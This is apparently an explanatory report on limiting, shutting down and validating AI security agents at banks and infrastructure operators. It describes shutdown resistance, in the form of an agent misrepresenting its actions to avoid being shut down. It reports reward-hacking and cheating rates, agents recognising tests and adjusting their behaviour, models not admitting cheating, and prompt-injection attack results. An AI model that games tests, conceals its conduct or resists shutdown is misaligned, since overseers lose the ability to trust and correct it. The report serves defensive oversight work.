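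The regulation also requires a kill function that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders. The firm must know which algorithm sent each order, and its monitoring system must raise alerts within five seconds. After a preset number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. An automatic shutoff like this would probably have stopped Knight's eighth server quickly.

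A firm can submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances, for a specific trade, and after its risk function has checked the order and a designated person has authorised it. An analyst who raises the agent's cap during an attack needs a similar but much faster procedure.

Human approval does not exempt a firm from these rules. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, explains that trading still counts as algorithmic if a computer has determined an order's price, timing or size, even when a person authorises every order. Banks should likewise keep the caps on agents even where an analyst approves each action, because people often approve things they shouldn't.

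The rules have not ended expensive mistakes. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Prices fell sharply in Nordic markets. The bank's limits reduced the damage, and a lower limit would have prevented it. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, later reviewed firms' controls and found that most firms had built controls into their trading, but that practices varied and were not always robust.

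### Where the comparison with trading fails

Knight's router ran fixed code, yet the firm did not foresee what it would do. A cap works whatever the cause of the fault, so it is useful for AI agents too, even though they are less predictable. But agents differ from Knight's router in four ways that make them harder to limit.

A trading firm can add up a thousand orders in dollars and compare the total with its capital. A security agent's actions have no common unit, so under a cap of 50 actions, disabling an intern's account counts the same as disabling a payment account. A bank using such an agent therefore has to set separate caps for each kind of action and target.

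An agent that reaches the limit on one tool may also switch to another. A trading algorithm stops trading when it reaches its order limit, but a language-model agent that can no longer disable accounts may reset passwords or block connections instead, because its task is still to remove the intruder. The bank therefore needs to limit the agent's total activity as well as its use of each tool.

The European kill function cancels trading orders that have not yet been executed. A security agent's actions, such as disconnecting a laptop, take effect immediately, so most of them have to be reversed rather than cancelled.

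The last difference is that stopping a security agent can help an intruder, while a broker that stops trading mainly loses business. The broker may also be left with shares it has to sell.

### Shutting an agent down

To stop an agent, the bank should close the program, refuse any new tool calls from the agent, withdraw its credentials and find whatever it has left running. Agents can start other agents or schedule tasks that may continue after the original agent stops. Hindustan Times reports that US banks are reviewing kill switches that are also meant to identify any processes an agent created.

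The shutdown switch must be outside the control of both the agent and its supplier. ASD's ACSC warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. For outsourced trading algorithms, ESMA advises that the firm should be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent. A bank's contract for an agentic security tool should include the same condition.

Rollback can mean returning the agent to an earlier version or reversing what it did. Returning to an earlier version is risky if nobody has tested it with the current systems, as Knight discovered. Reversing the agent's actions requires a record of the state before it acted. Suppose a faulty agent disables 50 accounts, two of which an analyst had already disabled for suspected fraud. If staff enable all 50, they reopen those two and might also reopen an account the agent was right to disable. Under a good procedure,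 staff restore the accounts that matter most to the business first and check each one for signs of an attack.

People also have to do an agent's work when it is unavailable, so US banks are testing backup processes. If the security agent investigates 600 cases a day and an analyst needs 15 minutes for each, replacing it takes 150 hours of work a day, or about 19 analysts. A bank that has reduced its team since buying the agent may not have that many.

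The realistic backup is a simpler system. The bank could keep its old rule that disconnects any laptop encrypting more than 500 files a minute, and have analysts examine only the most serious alerts. This would be less accurate than the agent but far better than nothing. The bank should run this way for a few hours every so often, so that the rule keeps working and staff remember how to manage without the agent.

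### Pumps, turbines and reactors

Operators of operational technology can use the layout of their networks to limit the scope of a deployment. Engineers often describe this layout with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels. In the waterworks, the tank's sensor and the pump are at level 0, the controller that switches the pump is at level 1, and the supervisory system that staff watch is at level 2. Level 3 holds the systems that serve the whole site, including the archive of past readings, and levels 4 and 5 are the office and business networks.

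An agent at level 4 may need readings from level 0 to predict when the pump will fail. If it logs in to the plant's network to fetch them, an attacker who takes over the agent can use the same connection. CISA and its partners prefer push-based designs, in which the plant sends the data out and the AI system has no lasting access to the plant. They also recommend one-way transfer where data must reach the business network. A data diode, a common device for this, has only a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the business side, so no command can travel back.

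This is a stronger limit than a software permission, because no misconfigured rule or stolen password can reverse the direction of the data. But it doesn't stop the agent from wrongly reporting that the pump is healthy, and an engineer may believe the report. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or what they can see and hear.

CISA's guidance states that systems such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", meaning decisions about physical danger, because AI can invent plausible but false information. For AI that controls equipment directly, the guidance recommends keeping a person involved and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also advises operators to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

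These restrictions sacrifice less in power stations and grids than they would in a bank, because fixed protective devices already disconnect faulty equipment in a fraction of a second. Forbidding an AI agent to do this work therefore does not leave it to a slow human. The lost benefits are mostly in optimisation and maintenance. One of CISA's examples is a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. If it is wrong, the operator may replace a part too early, which wastes money but is not dangerous.

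CISA lists autonomous defence of both office and plant systems among the possible uses at the business levels. During an attack, an agent there could cut the connection between the office and the plant while the pumps keep running, but only if the plant can run without the office. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, halted its whole pipeline as a precaution after ransomware struck its business network. An operator should find out which office systems its plant depends on before it lets an agent cut the connection.

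Nuclear regulation is stricter about data flows. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes one acceptable way to meet its binding cybersecurity rule for reactors. Under the guide, a plant places its safety systems in the most protected zone, which data may leave but not enter. A plant that follows the guide can't let an agent on its office network operate a safety system, however well the agent performs in tests. The Commission has not ruled out AI in general. In its 2023 AI strategic plan, it distinguishes levels of use, from AI that offers insight to a human decision-maker to machines that decide without human involvement, and expects the higher levels to need closer regulatory scrutiny.

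### Widening and narrowing scope

Where no such fixed barrier applies, a firm can use graduated autonomy. ASD's ACSC recommends evaluating an agent continuously to decide when to widen or narrow its scope, but leaves the criteria to each organisation.

For the security agent, the bank could require four things before each step:

1. The agent has handled enough cases of the kind it will face next, with an error rate that the risk team accepts.
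2. Staff have shut it down and reversed its actions in a drill, within the time that the exposure formula assumes.
3. The worst loss under the new caps is one the bank has agreed to bear.
4. Somebody other than the agent's business owner has approved the change.

The first condition refers to cases, not months, because an agent that has disconnected six laptops in a quiet quarter has proved very little.

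The bank should also expand the deployment along one dimension at a time. If it adds servers and night hours in the same week and mistakes increase, it can't tell which change caused them.

Narrowing an agent's scope should be faster than widening it. ASD's ACSC advises developers to build in automatic restrictions for when an agent behaves unexpectedly, so its scope can shrink without waiting for a committee to meet. The bank might use rules like these.

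| Event | Change in scope |
|---|---|
| The agent disconnects two healthy laptops in a day | An analyst approves every disconnection until the team finds the cause |
| The agent attempts an action outside its scope | It keeps read access only, and analysts take over containment |
| The supplier changes the model, or the bank adds a tool | The agent returns to the previous stage until it passes its tests again |
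| A shutdown drill takes twice as long as planned | The bank halves the agent's caps |

Suppliers will dislike the third rule because their new models are usually better. Safin and Balta argue that a stronger model can make fewer errors and so justify more autonomy. That is plausible, but the bank's record of good behaviour comes from the old model. The bank therefore has to base the new model's scope on that model's own record, although it may be able to widen the scope faster.

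### Why scope tends to creep

Critics of graduated autonomy can point out that its steps mostly give the agent more autonomy. Each extension looks small compared with the last, the people who ask for it want the agent to succeed, and a month without incidents seems like a good reason to agree. Suppose the bank lets the agent disconnect ten laptops an hour and doubles the limit each time it has caused no trouble. After nine doublings the limit is 5,120, so the agent could disconnect all 4,000 of the bank's laptops within an hour, even though nobody ever decided that it should be able to shut down the bank.

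ESMA warns of the same problem in trading, where a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that the firm has never tested. It lists changes that should make a firm consider retesting, including new markets or types of asset, different risk thresholds, changes to the kill switch and retrained machine-learning components. Most of these change the algorithm's scope but may leave the algorithm itself the same.

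One of Safin and Balta's examples shows how hard it is to tell creep from progress. A public-sector organisation used an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. At first an expert could be required to confirm each one. As accuracy improved, the designers sent only low-confidence cases to an expert. That may have been sensible, but the paper gives no error rates or threshold, so an outsider can't judge. Safin and Balta also class the emails as reversible because the recipient can correct a mistake, but a correction can't undo the disclosure of personal data to the wrong department.

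A bank can make creep harder by comparing each proposed scope with the original one instead of the latest, and by giving every scope an expiry date. If nobody renews a scope with fresh evidence, the agent goes back to the previous stage. The board can also set a ceiling that the security team can't raise, such as a maximum share of the bank's computers that an agent may take offline at once. With a ceiling of 2%, the agent could have at most 80 of the bank's 4,000 laptops offline at once, however high its hourly limit had risen.

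## Validation before production use

A limit of 80 laptops caps the harm the bank's security agent can do, but the bank still has to test whether the agent picks the right laptops. The tests run in stages, from invented alerts on a sealed network to real actions on a few real machines. Later stages are closer to real work, but mistakes there can do more harm, so testers try to find as many faults as possible early.

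### From a test network to live machines

Testing starts on a small copy of the bank's network, with a few dozen laptops and a dummy payment server. Testers send the agent invented alerts and let it act on them. They check that it names the right laptop, that the gateway blocks forbidden requests and that the shutdown switch works. They can also try things that would be reckless on the real network, such as crashing the laptop-management program in the middle of a disconnection. But the copy has none of the old servers missing from the inventory that a real network may have, so testers can't see how the agent would treat them. The test network also has to be properly sealed, unlike OpenAI's supposedly isolated environment in July.

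Replay uses the bank's own past alerts, so it measures accuracy on a realistic mix of cases. Its main weakness is that the record contains only what analysts collected at the time. If the agent requests a list of programs that nobody saved, the replay cannot supply it. If an analyst disconnected a laptop but the agent leaves it connected, nobody knows what the attacker would have done next. The model's training data may also include reports of last year's attacks, allowing it to recognise one it could not have worked out from the evidence. Testers should therefore include recent cases from after the model's training. Banks similarly test credit models on data from years that the developers did not use.

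In adversarial testing, people or programs try to make the agent misbehave, for example by hiding instructions in an email. In spring 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a competition in which nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, every agent failed at least once in each of four categories, and nearly every attack worked within ten tries. The best models have since become much harder to fool. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in Gray Swan's newer tests, attackers who had 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

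Adversarial tests are good at finding ways an agent can fail, but a low attack success rate is less reassuring than it looks because real attackers keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The agent then runs in shadow mode. Analysts handle the same live alerts as usual, preferably without seeing the agent's decisions, and the bank compares the two sets of decisions. This stage catches faults that arise from the bank's real data. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Luong Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a Vietnamese bank where an agent in shadow mode screened new customers for money laundering. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a badly configured rule dropped the accent marks from Vietnamese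 names. The bank would have been liable for the missed matches. The paper credits an automatic testing gate with finding the fault but elsewhere describes that gate as a proposed design, so it is unclear what found the fault.

Shadow mode can't show what happens after the agent acts, because its actions aren't carried out. If the agent orders a laptop disconnected, the laptop stays online, and the agent bases its next decisions on data from a machine it treats as isolated. The test also misses how people would react to a real disconnection, such as an attacker changing tactics or an employee calling the help desk.

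The bank learns about these consequences by letting the agent act on a small live group, such as 100 laptops in a few typical branches. The IT department would be a poor test group because its staff would fix their own laptops and never complain. However, a small group produces little evidence about rare faults. If the agent would disconnect 20 of the bank's 4,000 laptops on a typical day, it would make only about 15 disconnections a month in a group of 100.

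Some problems appear only in a wider release. A help desk that easily reconnects one laptop every other day may fall behind at 20 a day. The bank should therefore extend the agent to a few branches at a time and wait between groups, so that faults that develop slowly can appear before they affect everyone.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The CrowdStrike outage shows what can happen when an update to a trusted security product isn't released to a small group first. Customers could install new versions of CrowdStrike's program in stages and stay one or two versions behind. But the company also sent out small data files that the program used to detect new attack methods, and these went to all customers at once.

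On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty file for Windows computers. According to the company's analysis, this type of file had 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20. Earlier files of this type had worked because they accepted anything in the last field. The new file required a particular value there, so the program tried to read a twenty-first value that did not exist and read memory it should not have. Because the program ran in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

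CrowdStrike had tested this type of file in March and had released several without trouble, but none had used the last field. Its automatic checker approved the faulty file because the checker was also written on the mistaken assumption that the program supplied 21 values. Testing the file on a few real computers would have revealed the fault immediately.

The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many crashed computers could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand, and it took about ten days to get 99% of the Windows installations back online.

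CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages, starting with its own computers, and lets customers decide when and where to receive them. It also corrected the mismatch, added tests and hired two outside firms to review its code. If the first group had contained one in a thousand of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, about 8,500 would have gone down. This would still have disrupted their owners' work, but it would not have grounded airlines.

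When a security product's new detection file is released in stages, most computers miss the attack methods it would detect while the first group tests it. An hour's delay would have been worth that risk in July 2024. During a fast-moving attack, a supplier may reasonably shorten the wait, but it should still start with a first group, since a fault that crashes computers immediately will show up there within minutes.

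A bank that buys an agentic security tool has the same problem when the supplier changes the model or its instructions. It can ask for a contract that lets it delay changes, try each one on the 100 branch laptops first and update the payment servers last.

### Retesting after a change

Because retesting everything by hand would take too long, the bank can run the same 10,000 old alerts through the old and new versions and have analysts review only the cases where the two disagree. If they disagree on 150 alerts and each review takes 15 minutes, the work takes 37.5 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for the full set.

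The bank should first run the old version twice on the same alerts, because an agent may decide the same case differently on different days. If the two runs differ on 100 alerts, the 150 differences between the old and new versions are mostly noise. Comparing versions misses mistakes that both make, so analysts should also check a sample of the cases where the versions agree.

Luong Tuan and Sanyal propose enforcing such retests with a signed certificate tied to the agent's code, its model version and the rules it was tested against. Changing any of the three invalidates the certificate, and software then keeps the agent out of production. This would prevent staff from skipping a test under pressure, but it works only if the supplier tells the bank exactly which model version is running.

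### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent makes no mistakes in 300 test cases. Its true failure rate is probably above zero, and the question is how far above. If the agent fails each case with probability p, and the cases are independent, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the bank can rule out any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The limit is where

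(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean cases the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 20 errors a day for an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day.

The table assumes that an analyst needs four minutes to decide whether each test result was right.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Errors at 2,000 actions a day | Analyst time to check the trials |
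|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20 a day | 20 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 a day | 200 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 5 days | 2,000 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 1 every 50 days | 20,000 hours |

The 20,000 hours in the last row would take ten analysts a year, and the supplier would probably have changed the model by then. In the small live group, by contrast, a month with 15 disconnections and no failures rules out only failure rates above about 18%.

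A single failure in 300 cases raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. If the developers fix the fault and rerun the same 300 cases without a failure, the limit doesn't return to 1%, because they now know what is in the test. The bank needs to test the system on new cases.

The formula also fails if the cases are too similar. Three hundred alerts from one ransomware attack are closer to one trial than to 300, and alerts on office laptops provide almost no evidence about payment servers.

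The number of trials the bank needs depends on what it wants to prove. On the costs assumed earlier, isolating the payment server saves money on average if more than 71% of the alerts are real, and nine correct isolations in a row would be enough to show this. Few boards would accept nine, because the agent might still be wrong more than a quarter of the time, at $5 million a mistake. To show that fewer than one isolation in 100 is needless, the bank needs 300 correct isolations in a row, which would take six years of live work at 50 proposals a year. The bank could validate the agent on laptops within weeks, but for the payment server it will have to rely on simulated attacks and human approval for a long time.

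Errors also add up over a long investigation. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step investigation without a mistake only 82% of the time. For 99% of these investigations to be free of mistakes, the agent has to get each step right about 99.95% of the time. Testers can avoid assuming independence by counting how many whole investigations are free of mistakes, instead of how many steps are.

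### Two studies of testing in regulated fields

The bank learns nothing about rules that its tests don't cover, however many cases it runs. Luong Tuan and Sanyal tried to improve coverage by generating test cases from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, terms and regulations. They had a language model write cases in four ways: from the agent's role and industry alone, with a set of imaginary users, with text extracts from the ontology, or with the structured ontology itself. The 1,800 cases were for financial technology, insurance and healthcare in the United States, and for banking and insurance in Vietnam. The researchers compared them with a list of 125 legal requirements.

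The cases from the structured ontology covered 48.3% of the requirements, the most of any method but still less than half. Cases based on imaginary users covered 33.1%. The difference between these two methods was statistically significant, and it also appeared when two other models wrote the cases. However, the simplest method covered 41% and the text extracts 45%, and the ontology's lead over these could be due to chance.

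The researchers also planted 25 faults in the agents. The test cases from the structured ontology caught 40% of them, the lowest share of the four methods, although these differences could also be due to chance. A test that covers a rule can therefore still fail to detect when an agent breaks it.

One of the two researchers founded the company that develops the testing platform, and also designed the platform's ontology and the list of requirements. In the main experiment, a single AI model wrote the test cases and judged them. The researchers disclose both problems, and their unflattering results on fault detection make the paper more credible. Banks can still learn from it to ask suppliers who advertise thousands of simulated cases which rules those cases cover and how many planted faults they caught.

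Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, examines whether a score based on tests can predict which agents will fail later tests. The index uses a geometric mean to combine four marks out of 100, for the agent's behaviour, its instructions and tools, its evidence of compliance, and the organisation's control over it. A single low mark lowers a geometric mean more than an ordinary average, so an agent with marks of 2, 28, 55 and 50 scores about 20, although its average is 34. Some findings, such as a breach of the limits on tool use, keep the score below the level for release regardless of the other marks.

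Bousetouane tried the index on 12 agent configurations, which combined two fields (healthcare and finance), three language models and either weak or thorough instructions and safeguards. He scored each configuration on 25 test turns, then gave it a 10-turn exam with different traps. Eight configurations failed the exam. Across all pairs of one failing and one passing configuration, the failing one had the lower score in 98% of pairs, counting one tie as half.

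Twelve configurations are very few, and a checklist with two questions would have done better than the index. It would have sorted all 12 correctly, because every configuration with the weakest model or weak instructions failed and all the others passed. The index rated two of the failing configurations "ready with caveats", so a bank that followed it might have released them with some restrictions. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, and his own testing software both ran the exams and produced the scores.

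A larger test in the same paper, with 10,000 turns, is more useful. With thorough instructions and safeguards, the middle model's failures fell from 49.8% of turns to 0.5%, and the strongest model's fell from 49.0% to 0.8%. The weakest model improved too, but still failed 52% of the time. Because the instructions, tool descriptions and safeguards all changed together, we cannot tell which mattered most. Still, the effect is large enough to be a strong reason to retest an agent after changing its instructions, even if the model stays the same.

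### Cheating in tests and at work

The agents failed 42% of the time across those 10,000 turns, but Bousetouane warns against expecting the same rate in production because he designed the traps to cause failures. The same warning applies to the best-known figures on how often agents cheat.

On 1 December Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares AI models on 17 sets of tests. One set measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. A security agent might do this by marking difficult alerts as harmless to clear its queue. iAfrica reports that reward hacking rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each had a rate of 4.1%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and controls what it publishes, but it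 also runs private evaluations for AI labs.

A test scenario deliberately gives the model a chance to cheat, but a working agent may meet such chances often or hardly ever. The expected number of incidents is roughly

actions × share of actions with a chance to cheat × cheating rate.

If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and 1% of them offer a loophole, it has 20 chances a day to cheat. A model that exploits 0.8% of those chances cheats about once every six days, and one that exploits 62.8% cheats about 13 times a day. If only one action in 10,000 offers a loophole, the first model cheats less than once a year and the second about once every eight days. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that agents meet such chances many times a day in ordinary work. That may be true of programming, but a bank would have to check its own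 agent's work for loopholes.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. Opus 5.5 cheats 11% of the time on CheatBench, a similar test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. That is nearly three times its rate at Gray Swan but still the best result on CheatBench, where Grok and Gemini models cheated at least 75% of the time. Grok and Gemini models were also at the bottom of Gray Swan's list, so the order of the models seems more dependable than the percentages. A bank can use these tests to choose a model, but it needs shadow mode to estimate how often its agent will go wrong.

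### Agents that recognise a test

Some evidence supports the objection that agents behave differently when tested. Forkast describes how the research organisation Apollo tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would deliberately underperform. The model tried to work out what the test was for and adjust its behaviour accordingly. Its guess was completely wrong in about 70% of the cases Apollo examined, so the strategy didn't work, but a more capable model may guess better.

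Asking an agent about its behaviour is not a good way to validate it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. In some cases they may have misunderstood the rules. Every model the institute tested for cheating attempted it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

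A better approach is to make the tests hard to distinguish from real work. In shadow mode the alerts are real, so the agent has fewer clues that it is in a test. It may still detect that its orders have no effect, so the software should return realistic replies, such as confirmation that the laptop is offline. The bank can also insert invented alerts into the agent's live queue and block any resulting action. If the agent wrongly disconnects healthy laptops in 2% of open tests and 6% of hidden ones, the bank knows that its open tests understate the error rate. If the two rates match, that is good evidence against the objection, at least for the kinds of alert the bank tried.

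### Faults that appear only in use

Some faults will get through validation because nobody could have tested for them. Attackers may invent new methods, the bank may buy another bank with a different network, or a supplier may change the format of its alerts. The bank therefore has to keep measuring the agent's performance after release.

Suppose the agent normally disables two innocent employees' accounts a day, and a change in the bank's data doubles that number. On any one day, the increase could easily be chance. Over a week, the bank would expect 14 mistakes normally and 28 after the change. If the weekly count varies as it usually does for rare, independent events, an alarm set at 22 mistakes a week would catch the problem within a week about nine times out of ten. It would also give a false alarm about once every eight months, which is tolerable.

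Monitoring of this kind works for frequent mistakes that do little harm. It is nearly useless for an error that happens once in three years and stops all the bank's payments, because the bank gets no warning before the damage occurs. For the most harmful actions, the bank has to rely on permissions, caps and human approval, even after a long period of good results.

### Independent validation and the guidance of April 2026

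Banks were validating models long before they had AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidance on credit scoring models in 1997. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve published general guidance on model risk, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, adopted the 2011 guidance in 2017.

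When a bank has a model that predicts which borrowers will default, specialists who did not build it examine its assumptions and data, compare its predictions with what borrowers did, and keep checking it while the bank uses it. Supervisors call this "effective challenge" if the specialists have the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps these principles but is more flexible, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Validation should generally come before a model's first use. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The principles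 also apply to models from outside suppliers, even when the supplier keeps the code secret.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". According to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, the older guidance, SR 11-7, was based on the assumption that a model had a limited scope and stable parameters, and that people could reconstruct its decisions afterwards. Part of the difficulty is that this assumption doesn't hold for an agent that gains a new tool every month.

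The exclusion has an odd result in the security operations centre. Monitoring software that uses statistics to spot unusual behaviour probably counts as a model under SR 26-2. The bank's fixed rule, which disconnects any laptop that encrypts too many files, does not, because it involves no statistical theory. The AI agent is also outside the guidance, although it is the least predictable of the three and all three can take the same laptop offline.

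The exclusion doesn't let a bank skip testing. The same footnote says that a bank's risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tools the guidance doesn't cover. SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. But they can act against unsafe practices, or against a bank that breaks the law because it managed a model badly.

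American Banker (2026) criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out how to handle AI, especially agents. The criticism is fair, because the guidance does not specify how many tests are enough. Still, applying the old guidance unchanged might have been worse, since a bank could have validated an agent thoroughly in January and treated the approval as good for the year. The agencies said they would ask the public about banks' use of AI, including agents (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

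The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners that covers generative and agentic AI. OCC (2026) calls the technology "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order, but the framework applies to ordinary systems. The OCC suggests judging risk by the possible consequences rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need more validation than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

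According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the framework recognises that testing a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or its supplier changes it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that the framework suggests banks may reassess each use after a material change and monitor for rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as for average performance. The framework imposes no new requirements, and banks do not have to use it to assess themselves.

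In October, two people told Reuters that the three agencies were already asking banks what limits apply to their AI systems, how staff monitor and approve the systems' actions, and whether the bank can trace an agent's decisions. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), the Reuters story carried by Khaleej Times, reports that the questions also cover the use of agents in cyber defence. A bank with test results, shadow-mode records and a change history will find these questions much easier to answer.

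### Live testing under supervision

Supervisors can also help banks find faults that appear only in use. The FDIC has asked for comments on how its technology examinations could distinguish badly managed AI from properly controlled experiments. In the request, quoted in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the agency accepts that banks may need room to try and improve new tools before fully integrating them into critical production systems. Making this distinction would help banks test agents, because a bank that expects criticism for every failed trial has a reason to run fewer.

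Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has gone further with AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms try their systems on real customers in a controlled setting. A separate FCA programme, the Supercharged Sandbox, serves firms that are still experimenting. The second group of firms in AI Live Testing began in April 2026 and should finish by the end of the year, according to FCA (2026). The group includes Barclays, Lloyds and UBS. Retail Banker International (2026) lists uses including payments by AI agents, money-laundering checks and investment guidance, but none that involve network defence.

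Live testing exposes an agent to real customers and data while the regulator is watching, so firms and the regulator can learn about a fault before hundreds of other firms have it. But the firms applied to take part and may be more careful than average or have chosen their safest projects, so good results would not show that a typical firm could do as well. A small trial is also subject to the rule of three, so it will miss most rare faults even if the regulator supervises it perfectly.

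A security agent would be harder to include because the regulator cannot schedule real attacks. A bank could instead stage attacks on a few live branches, with the regulator's knowledge, and let the agent respond. Europe's financial regulators already oversee staged attacks on banks' live systems under the TIBER-EU programme, so adding an agent to the defenders would be a fairly small step.

The FCA plans to publish its evaluation of AI Live Testing in the first quarter of 2027. The most useful figure it could include is the number of faults that firms missed in earlier tests but found when testing with real customers.

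## What AI security tools are allowed to do

Firms tend to set an agent's autonomy separately for each security function, because a month of good test results may justify letting the bank's agent sort alerts but not isolate the payment server. The last column of this table is a generalisation from official guidance and surveys of many industries, so a particular bank may be stricter or looser.

| Function | What the tool needs to reach | What a wrong action does | Autonomy buyers usually grant |
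|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting alerts | Alerts and the inventory of machines | Hides a real attack | Fairly high, with people checking samples |
| Investigating | Logs, emails and account records, to read only | Misleads analysts or leaks data | High for gathering evidence, low for the verdict |
| Containment | Controls over devices, accounts and connections | Stops healthy systems | Human approval, except for some small, reversible steps |
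| Patching | Source code and a way to install software | Crashes a service | AI ranks flaws and drafts fixes, and people approve installation |
| Simulated attack | A route into the firm's systems | Damages live systems or reaches another company's | People choose the targets and supervise |

### Sorting alerts

A sorting agent reads each alert, checks facts such as who uses the machine, and either closes the alert or passes it to an analyst. It doesn't need any tool that can disconnect a machine, so its mistakes don't immediately interrupt anyone's work.

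If an AI agent takes a laptop offline by mistake, the employee using it will call the help desk. Closing an alert about a real attack is a more worrying mistake because nobody is prompted to report it.

Many security teams have reason to accept this risk because they already ignore many alerts. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that companies face more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many organisations never investigate nearly half of theirs. Suppose ten of 3,000 alerts are real and analysts have time to examine 1,500. If they picked alerts at random, they would miss five real ones. An agent that passed on 90% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones would miss only one and leave the analysts with 308 to examine. This comparison somewhat overstates the agent's advantage, because analysts start with the alerts that look most serious and would probably miss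 fewer than five real ones.

The analysts could use some of the time they save to check the alerts the agent closed. If they examined 200 of the 2,692 alerts it closed each day, they would find about two of the 30 real ones it missed in a month. That would show that the agent misses real alerts, but it would not stop most of the attacks.

Most teams do not measure such misses. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on a survey of 536 IT and security professionals by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Only 25% tracked the share of real threats that their AI caught, while 45% tracked savings in time and cost. A team that measured only time saved would rate an agent highly even if it closed every alert, including those for real threats.

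Banks have automated part of this work for years. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, told regulators in a 2021 letter that banks used language-processing software to detect fraudulent emails, so investigators could focus on fewer, riskier cases. American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* (2026) cites the letter as evidence that using AI to support analysts is an established practice.

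### Investigating

An investigating agent collects evidence about an alert and explains what probably happened. Analysts who do this by hand search five to seven separate tools, according to American Banker, so an agent that takes over the work needs read access to most of them.

Buyers grant read access fairly freely because reading changes nothing on the live systems. Investigation was the most common use of AI in the SANS survey, at 47%. However, about two thirds of respondents said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often each team used the tool, since 20 bad leads in 100 investigations would be far worse than 20 in 50,000.

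Missing data is a common cause of bad conclusions. In Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026), 84% of 100 security leaders said their tools could not reach all their log data, and 65% had seen at least one investigation stall for that reason. Strike48 sells security agents and recommends connecting them to all of a firm's data. This would improve the agent's conclusions, but it would also let an attacker who hijacked the agent see nearly everything the firm records.

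A bank can reduce that risk by limiting each search to the case under investigation. An agent investigating the laptop in the mortgage department could read the records for that laptop and its user, but would need new approval to read the chief executive's email. The bank should also give the agent no way to send data outside the bank.

### What went wrong at a lender and a food producer

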